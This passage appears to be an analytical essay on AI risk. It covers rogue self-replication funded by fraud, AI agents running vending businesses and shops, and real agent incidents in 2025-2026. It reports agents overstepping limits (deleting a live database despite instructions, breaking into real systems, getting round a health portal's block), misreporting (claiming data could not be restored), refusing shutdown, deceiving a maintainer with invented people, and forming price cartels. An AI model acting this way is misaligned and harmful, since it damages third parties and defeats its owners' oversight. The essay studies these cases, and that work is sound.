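In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), METR examined whether AI agents outside human control could earn money, buy computing power and copy themselves on a large scale. It found no decisive barrier. One of its examples was a common fraud in which someone poses as a company's boss or supplier and asks for a payment by email. METR estimated that agents with 5% of this market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They could then buy graphics cards through shell companies.

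An agent could learn this fraud from feedback, and most people who don't fall for it just delete the message. Spending the money might be harder, because governments struggle to stop online fraud but can pressure the companies that sell computing power. More copies of the agent can do more work but are easier to detect. Even a large population of such agents would probably have far less computing power than the leading AI companies. METR's analysis was an argument about what was possible, and it didn't show that any model could do all this.

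The British government's AI Security Institute has tested some of the skills an AI would need to gather resources. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models' success rate on simplified self-replication tasks rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The tasks included obtaining computing power and passing identity checks, according to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*.

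UK AISI cautions that success in a controlled setting doesn't mean a model could copy itself under real conditions. Its test suite, RepliBench, runs in a closed environment, uses simulated payment and cloud services where possible, and tests the parts of the process separately. UK AISI says a model that can't do every part probably can't replicate by itself, but a model that can do them all might still fail at the whole process.

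Suppose that replication has five parts and a model has an independent 60% chance of completing each one on any attempt. If it gets one attempt at each part, it has only an 8% chance of completing all five. If it gets up to three, its chance rises to 94% for each part and 72% for all five. Being able to try again after a failure therefore matters as much here as it does in business. A model can usually try again in a simulation, but a real bank may report a customer whose documents look false.

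### Agents in charge of vending machines

The best evidence on whether AI agents can earn money comes from Andon Labs, a start-up that lets them run simulated and real businesses. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a paper by its founders, tested whether agents could run a simulated vending machine over a long period. It notes that many imagined AI disasters require the ability to acquire capital.

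Each agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day to operate the machine. The agent had to find suppliers, order goods, set prices and keep the machine stocked. Over five runs, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and goods, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476, less than it started with, and every model had runs that went badly wrong.

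Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a later version that lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record in the summer of 2026 with an average final balance of $11,182. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which three models ran competing machines.

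*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a larger business and based its customers on real sales records. Each agent ran 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. It started with 40,000 yuan, bought stock for a shared warehouse and paid 35 yuan whenever staff visited a machine. Shi and colleagues ran each model three times and compared the results with those of a fixed rule that orders stock based on the previous 30 days' sales.

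| Who ran the machines | Final assets (yuan) | Growth over 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,000 | 7.7-fold |
| Fixed rule | 211,000 | 5.3-fold |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,000 | 3.7-fold |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134,000 | 3.3-fold |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,000 | 2.6-fold |
| Kimi K3 | 92,000 | 2.3-fold |

On average, every model more than doubled its money in about six months, and all 15 runs finished with more than they started with. The fixed rule did better than four of the five models, although it assumes little beyond next month's sales resembling last month's. This is strong evidence that an agent can make money in a stable business without much foresight, at least in a simulation whose profit margins Shi and colleagues chose.

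The agents could also easily have paid for their own computing. GPT-6.1 Sol, which had the lowest return on its running costs, still gained 1,117 yuan (well over $100) for every dollar spent on running it.

But the growth didn't compound as it does in the ten-year example. Shi and colleagues found that in 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly during days 136 to 165 than during days 16 to 45. Changes in the weather and holidays may explain some of the slowdown. Growth was also limited because the business had only 20 machines, each holding at most 200 items. To keep doubling, an agent would have to move into other kinds of business, where its habits might not work.

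### Shops with real customers

Real businesses have been harder for AI to run. In 2025, a version of Claude called Claudius began selling snacks and other goods to the staff in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money at first. After Anthropic switched to newer models and gave Claudius better tools, weeks with a loss became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test the agent, and they talked it into giving away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

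Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, told Fortune in June 2026 that he didn't think people could run the office vending machine much better. He has an interest in saying so, but he also said that agents do best in simple businesses. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a trial in which about 25 Fortune journalists asked an agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and ordered everything the night before.

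Andon Labs' most ambitious experiment is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that an AI agent called Luna has managed since April 2026. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Luna received $100,000 and a credit card. It has two human employees and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Soon after opening, the shop had lost about $13,000, and Luna calculated that the shop needed to take in about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which cites Bloomberg.

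KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna also forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Five months after the opening, a Slashdot headline based on a local reporter's visit said the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. Many new shops lose money, so this alone doesn't show that a person would have done better.

### Why the businesses went wrong

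The skeptic would expect these failures to come from a lack of foresight, but most of them have other causes.

| Business | What went wrong | Likely cause | Poor foresight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Tried to stock goods that hadn't arrived, then declared the business closed | Misread the delivery schedule | No |
| Project Vend | Sold metal cubes at a loss when staff asked for discounts | Training to be helpful | Mostly not |
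| Fortune trial | Recorded purchases that it hadn't made | Too many requests at once | No |
| AutoVend, Kimi K3 | Reordered a product that wasn't selling, with 2,158 units already in the warehouse | Repeated an old order | Partly |
| AutoVend, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Paid for a visit that added only four items to a machine | Ignored the likely return | Yes |
| Andon Market | Ordered too many kinds of scented candle | Misjudged demand | Probably |

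Memory caused trouble too. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after somebody reminded it of a policy it had written. Better prediction would not have helped Luna remember the policy. But memory limits didn't explain every failure, as Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when an agent's working memory filled up and when things went wrong.

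Bad memory is a serious problem for slow accumulation, which depends on keeping what works. In one AutoVend run, GLM-5.3-Flash ordered staff to put four units of a product into each of four machines when the warehouse had only three units left. It corrected the mistake that day, then gave the same four impossible orders five days later. Shi and colleagues found little evidence that the agents' businesses improved as they gained experience.

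Project Vend improved, but people did much of the learning. Anthropic says one of the most useful changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before it answered a customer. Engineers noticed that it wasn't doing this, worked out a procedure and added it to the instructions. Claudius also got a second agent as its manager, which cut the number of discounts by about 80% but tripled the number of refunds. The manager ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same weaknesses. An AI that had to survive without engineers would need another way to correct faults that all its copies shared.

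Bankruptcy could still correct some mistakes by removing the copies that make them. This works only if other copies avoid those mistakes. If every copy gives its stock away to persuasive customers, for example, no better version is left to keep.

Foresight seems to matter more as the business gets more complicated. *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store* quotes Backlund telling reporters that Luna could do all the individual tasks of running a shop but might lack "something more strategic". Running a vending machine means repeating the same few decisions, while a shop owner has to choose a neighbourhood, a range of goods and a lease, and may not find out for a year whether the combination works.

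### Whether gathering resources already requires agency

But slow accumulation may take more foresight than the loop suggests. Constantin doubts that a system can robustly gather resources without agency. An agent that has learned to run a vending machine stops earning if its supplier closes or the bank freezes its account. To recover, it has to remember that its goal was money and find another way to get it. If that takes the kind of planning the skeptic says AI lacks, the premise rules out slow accumulation as well as sudden takeover.

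Some experiments support this view. After the delivery mistake in Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet noticed that it was still paying the daily fee for a business it thought it had closed, and tried to contact the FBI. Claudius and its manager sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" all night. Agents that forget their purpose so easily won't build a fortune over ten years, although both cases involved models from 2024 and 2025.

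However, the aim doesn't have to be stored inside the model. Willison reports in *Project Vend* that Claudius' instructions told it to "generate profits" and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. AutoVend's agents received their finances in a new message every simulated day. A few lines of text can remind an agent of its aim, and the text can be copied along with the agent.

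A population of agents can be persistent even when its individual members aren't. One agent that loses its supplier may fail completely while a copy with a different supplier survives. Having copies doesn't help if they all depend on one bank or one provider of computing power, and it doesn't help much against people who are looking for the remaining copies. Constantin's argument is therefore weak for small sums in quiet markets and stronger for a large fortune that people are trying to take away.

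Agents may also have more of the missing ability than she thought. Andon Labs tested Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, in simulated business competition. According to *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the model planned to control a competitor's prices by supplying it with goods, and wrote of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". In other simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

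This looks like an agent working out the consequences of an action in order to gain influence. But the model may instead have reproduced a familiar idea, since business books are full of advice on making customers dependent. The rival would be just as dependent on the agent under either explanation.

### Whose money it is

In all the real experiments, the money belongs to people. Andon Labs signed the lease for Andon Market and is the employees' legal employer. Anthropic didn't let Claudius make payments, so a person had to approve each purchase. Andon Labs would own any fortune Luna made, and it could close the shop.

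An AI that gathered money for itself would face difficulties that an AI working for an owner does not. It would need a bank account without being a legal person, and would have to hide that it controlled the account. Anyone who discovered it could report it, and no owner would defend it in court. None of the business experiments tested these difficulties, and the self-replication tests covered only parts of them in simulation. There is therefore much better evidence that AI can earn money for an owner than that it can do so for itself.

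A company that AI runs for its owners can also grow far beyond the size at which a hidden agent would attract an investigation. Banks want its business, and governments have no reason to stop it as long as it obeys the law. When a decision requires foresight, the owners can make it themselves or hire someone who can. Petersson expects companies that "basically have no humans in them at all" to undercut established firms, though these companies would still have shareholders.

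The owners can stop the agent as long as they keep control of it and are willing to intervene. When a Fortune journalist told Vendo to shut down and let a person take over, it refused, but the journalist didn't own it, and Lichtenberg doesn't suggest that Andon Labs had lost control. The owners of a profitable company might be less willing to intervene, and if many companies came to depend on AI, this threat would merge with gradual disempowerment.

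The kind of selection that Christiano describes could also blur the distinction. If a company keeps whichever agents earn the most, and those agents also spend the most on computing power, it will end up with agents that habitually buy it. The owners will see the cost in their accounts but may see no reason to object while profits are rising. They would still own the computing power, but the agents would decide how to use more and more of it.

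## Accidents caused by agents that cannot foresee consequences

An agent that habitually buys too much computing power costs its owner money. A similar habit could do far more damage in a hospital or a bank. A lack of foresight should increase the danger from accidents, whereas it either limits the AI or makes little difference for the threats discussed so far.

LeCun said in an April 2026 lecture that acting without predicting the outcome might be dangerous. In the same lecture, he called current language models "intrinsically unsafe", The Brown Daily Herald reported. This is compatible with his view that they pose no existential threat, because an agent that can't plan a takeover can still do a lot of damage.

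### How a useful habit causes harm

Suppose an agent manages computers, and in training it could always safely free up a full disk by deleting the oldest files, because they were spare copies. A hospital then starts using the agent. There, the oldest files are the only scans of patients treated years ago, and the agent deletes them when the disk fills up. An agent with foresight would have recognized beforehand that deleting these files would permanently destroy the scans.

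LeCun complains in his slides that agents have to learn by imitating enormous numbers of examples or through massive simulation. Some situations will look like the familiar ones but differ in the one respect that matters, no matter how many examples an agent has imitated.

If the habit does harm in one action out of 10,000, a company running 1,000 agents that each take 100 actions a day will have ten harmful actions a day. If the agents could foresee and avoid nine out of ten of these harms, there would be one a day.

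Training can teach an agent without foresight to take precautions, such as copying files before deleting them or asking a person first. These habits work as long as the danger resembles one from training. People can also add protection outside the agent, such as backups it can't reach. Foresight is only one safeguard, so an accident usually does lasting damage only if others fail too.

### What went wrong in 2025 and 2026

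AI agents have already caused harm that nobody wanted, but not all of these cases are evidence that a lack of foresight causes accidents. A case counts only if the agent failed to foresee the harm. The agent may instead have foreseen it and continued, or acted on false information from the people who deployed it.

In one of two data-loss cases from July 2025, a user asked Google's Gemini command-line agent to move his files into a new folder. The agent failed to create the folder but carried on as if it existed, and each file it moved overwrote the one before. This is close to what the skeptic would expect, but the agent was wrong about the current state of the computer as well as the effect of its next action. Checking whether the folder existed would have been enough to prevent the loss.

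In the other case, a coding agent made by Replit deleted an investor's live database, with records on more than 1,200 executives, after he had told it to change nothing. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. The agent later said that it had panicked, but a language model can produce such an explanation without access to what caused its behaviour. It may have failed to foresee the deletion, or it may have ignored his instruction.

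A more alarming incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a computer-security challenge on simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but he refused. According to Scientific American, AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour by an agent towards a real person without specific instructions to deceive.

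The agent invented people to vouch for its code, and when someone questioned the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It seems to have predicted other people's reactions fairly well, even though its plan failed. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that the people it was dealing with were real. In some runs, faulty instructions had led it to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution, but it behaved similarly in runs where it had everything it needed. Nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. The case fits foreseen harm or bad instructions better than a lack of foresight.

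False information played a larger part in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed the same month. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. These six runs affected three organisations.

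The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company, but continued. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. An unnamed research model broke into another company, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public code library. Before doing so, it had correctly noted that this would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if the internet was real. It then convinced itself that the internet wasn't real, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that somebody had staged the environment. The software ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company that the model didn't know existed. The model didn't foresee harm to that company, but it had foreseen this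 kind of harm and was wrong about whether its environment was real.

The Australian case is the hardest to classify. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it tried and failed to get unpublished data from a government health institute, then got into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It retrieved public and non-public files. Officials quoted in BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* say that the portal had blocked the agent's request before the agent found a way round the restriction. They believe the agent saw no personal medical information.

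This could be a habit from training, which rewards an agent for persisting until it finds an answer. That persistence is useful when searching a library, but it can lead the agent to break into a closed portal. But the refusal was a fairly clear sign that the files were off limits, so the agent may have known it was intruding and continued anyway. OpenAI's notice to the Australian agency described what the agent had done, but the quoted parts don't mention what it expected to happen.

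So the lost files offer some support for the argument, the database and the portal perhaps some, and the British and Anthropic tests very little. As in the attack on Hugging Face, the agents in those tests often predicted consequences but misunderstood their situation or disregarded their predictions. But these cases are a poor sample, because break-ins at companies and governments lead to investigations, whereas someone who loses a folder of photographs may tell only a friend. Ordinary failures of foresight could therefore be much more common than the published record suggests.

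The cases also raise a problem for the guardrails LeCun proposes for systems with world models, which are meant to ensure that "by construction, they will not knowingly produce actions that will produce dangerous results". Such guardrails would probably have saved the hospital's scans. But they cover only dangers the system knows about, and Mythos 5 went ahead because it was wrong about whether the internet was real. A guardrail that relied on the same mistaken belief would have allowed the action.

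### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

Six break-ins and a lost database are a long way from a catastrophe, but the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes how small harms could lead to one. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she proposes an "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken the systems that society depends on, until a modest shock causes a collapse from which people can't recover. She compares it to climate change, where greenhouse gas emissions that each seem minor add up. Most writing on existential risk from AI is instead about a single decisive event, such as a superintelligence turning on humanity.

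Her scenario is set in 2040, when AI runs much of daily life. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

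Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. People no longer trust official information, which makes it harder to restore order. Small faults in the AI systems that run hospitals and communications become serious. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

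These accidents would add up to a catastrophe only if many AI systems each did local damage and that damage spread between the economy, politics and the armed forces, which depend on one another. The disruptions would also have to make each other worse, and society would have to lose its ability to correct them.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows why the last condition matters so much. Suppose a society can absorb 100 points of damage before it collapses. Each accident uses up one point of this capacity, and each month people restore a fixed share of whatever is missing. The loss then levels off at

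accidents per month / share restored per month.

If two accidents a month each remove one point and the society restores 10% of its shortfall each month, the shortfall settles at 2 / 0.10 = 20 points. The table shows what happens when a shock then removes another 50 points.

| Accidents per month | Share restored per month | Capacity before the shock | Capacity after the shock |
|---|---|---|---|
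| 2 | 10% | 80 | 30 |
| 6 | 10% | 40 | None, it collapses |
| 2 | 3% | 33 | None, it collapses |

The same shock is survivable only in the first row. Slower repair does as much harm here as tripling the number of accidents. The skeptic's premise is a reason to expect more accidents, but we can't infer from it how quickly people would repair the damage.

The premise also makes one part of Kasirzadeh's story more plausible. A continent-wide blackout would put thousands of agents into unfamiliar conditions on the same day, so their habits would become unreliable when people most needed the agents.

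The scenario is weaker support for a catastrophe by accident. Somebody orchestrates the cyberattack, and much of the earlier damage comes from deliberate propaganda, surveillance and crime. The hypothesis doesn't require the shock to be intentional, so an accident could replace the attack. But the accident would have to be enormous, since the attack cuts the power on three continents, which would be a disaster even for a healthy society.

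Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, citing COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can travel, but it is also evidence that a connected world can recover, since scientists had vaccines within a year and most economies rebounded within a few years.

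She also considers the objection that such a complex process can't be predicted or tracked. She replies that complexity makes the account more realistic, and that better monitoring and simulations could find the thresholds at which damage becomes dangerous. Until someone finds them, it is hard to distinguish a society that is slowly weakening from one that is coping with many problems. She gives no probability for the accumulative route, and argues only that there is no inherent reason to think it less plausible than the decisive one.

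### From an accident to a catastrophe

Most accidents stay local, and people change their systems or rules afterwards. Replit separated its customers' test databases from their live ones. AISI isolated the machines within about an hour of the alarm, and is adding monitoring that can block a running agent and tighter limits on internet access. Anthropic stopped its security tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, and OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) lists a temporary halt in training among the consequences. Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The recommendations include a new regulator and a duty to report such incidents within a set time.

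The damage was also small by the standards of ordinary crime. Australia withstood a more damaging cyberattack, disclosed in 2024, on the prescription service MediSecure. That attack exposed the personal and health information of about 12.9 million people and eventually forced the company into administration, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

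However, repairs can start only when somebody notices the damage. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, and the company found it in late July, after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted it to look. The two affected organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. OpenAI recorded the Medicare break-in about eight weeks after it happened and took another four weeks to email the Australian agency, at an address meant for tips from the public. The agency's security team read the message a day and a half later. In a country where agents caused many such incidents, delays like these would lower the share of damage that people repaired each month.

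An accident would be catastrophic only if it disrupted systems that people can't do without for long, such as power, water, payments or hospitals. None of the agents in these incidents is known to have disrupted such a system. The Medicare portal held statistics, and doctors could treat patients without it.

Many agents would also have to share the fault, as copies of one model might, and fail together, as in the sudden breakdown Christiano describes. The British tests suggest that different models may not share a fault, since five of the seven stayed within bounds and one accounted for nearly all the trouble. If a society used several models, then, only some of its agents might fail at once. But different models can depend on the same contractor. On 29 July, Irregular also told OpenAI about an incident involving OpenAI's models in Irregular's tests. Even if the two companies' incidents had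 different causes, a flaw in one contractor's environment could affect competitors who share nothing else.

Finally, the harm would have to spread faster than people could stop it. Mythos 5's software reached 15 systems, but the code library's automatic security removed it after about an hour.

An accident in July 2024 met all three conditions without involving an AI agent. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, one at a time. Nearly all the affected computers were working again within two weeks.

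Even a shared fault that spreads quickly through critical systems may not be enough to cause a catastrophe. The repairs would also have to fail, perhaps because the fault destroyed the backups, or because the people who once knew how to restart the systems had left that work to the same agents. The skeptic's premise makes the original mistake more likely, but it is no reason to expect the repairs to fail, except where people have handed those to AI too.

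### Whether anyone would trust such agents with so much

One objection is that nobody would put agents this unreliable in charge of a power grid. The worse agents were at foreseeing harm, the less people would let them do, which would limit the harm they could cause. Some operators do restrict agents this way. Anthropic required a person to approve every purchase by its shopkeeping agent, even though a mistaken order of snacks would have cost the company little.

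Other organisations have given agents more freedom than they could safely use. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. OpenAI resumed its tests in July after agents had taken over an internal service. These organisations specialise in the dangers of AI, so an ordinary company would probably not be more careful.

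Unreliability of this kind is also hard to detect. Suppose an agent does serious harm once in 10,000 tasks, and a company tests it on 1,000 before trusting it. The chance that the test turns up no serious harm is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. To be 95% sure of catching the fault, the company would need to test about 30,000 tasks. Even then, it would find only faults that appear under the test conditions, and the skeptic expects failures under other conditions.

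AI companies certainly run agents on a large scale internally. Information Age reports that OpenAI found the Medicare incident in a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A fault that appeared once in a million runs would appear a thousand times in a billion. But neither these test and training runs nor counts of firms that use AI show that agents control anything society depends on.

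The objection is probably right about a nuclear plant, where regulators demand evidence of safety and separate systems can shut the reactor down. It is less convincing for the ordinary software that critical services also depend on. When CrowdStrike's security software failed in 2024, hospitals postponed operations, although they had never decided to make surgery depend on it. An agent that maintains a supplier's software could affect hospitals in the same way, even if nobody there had judged whether the agent was reliable enough.
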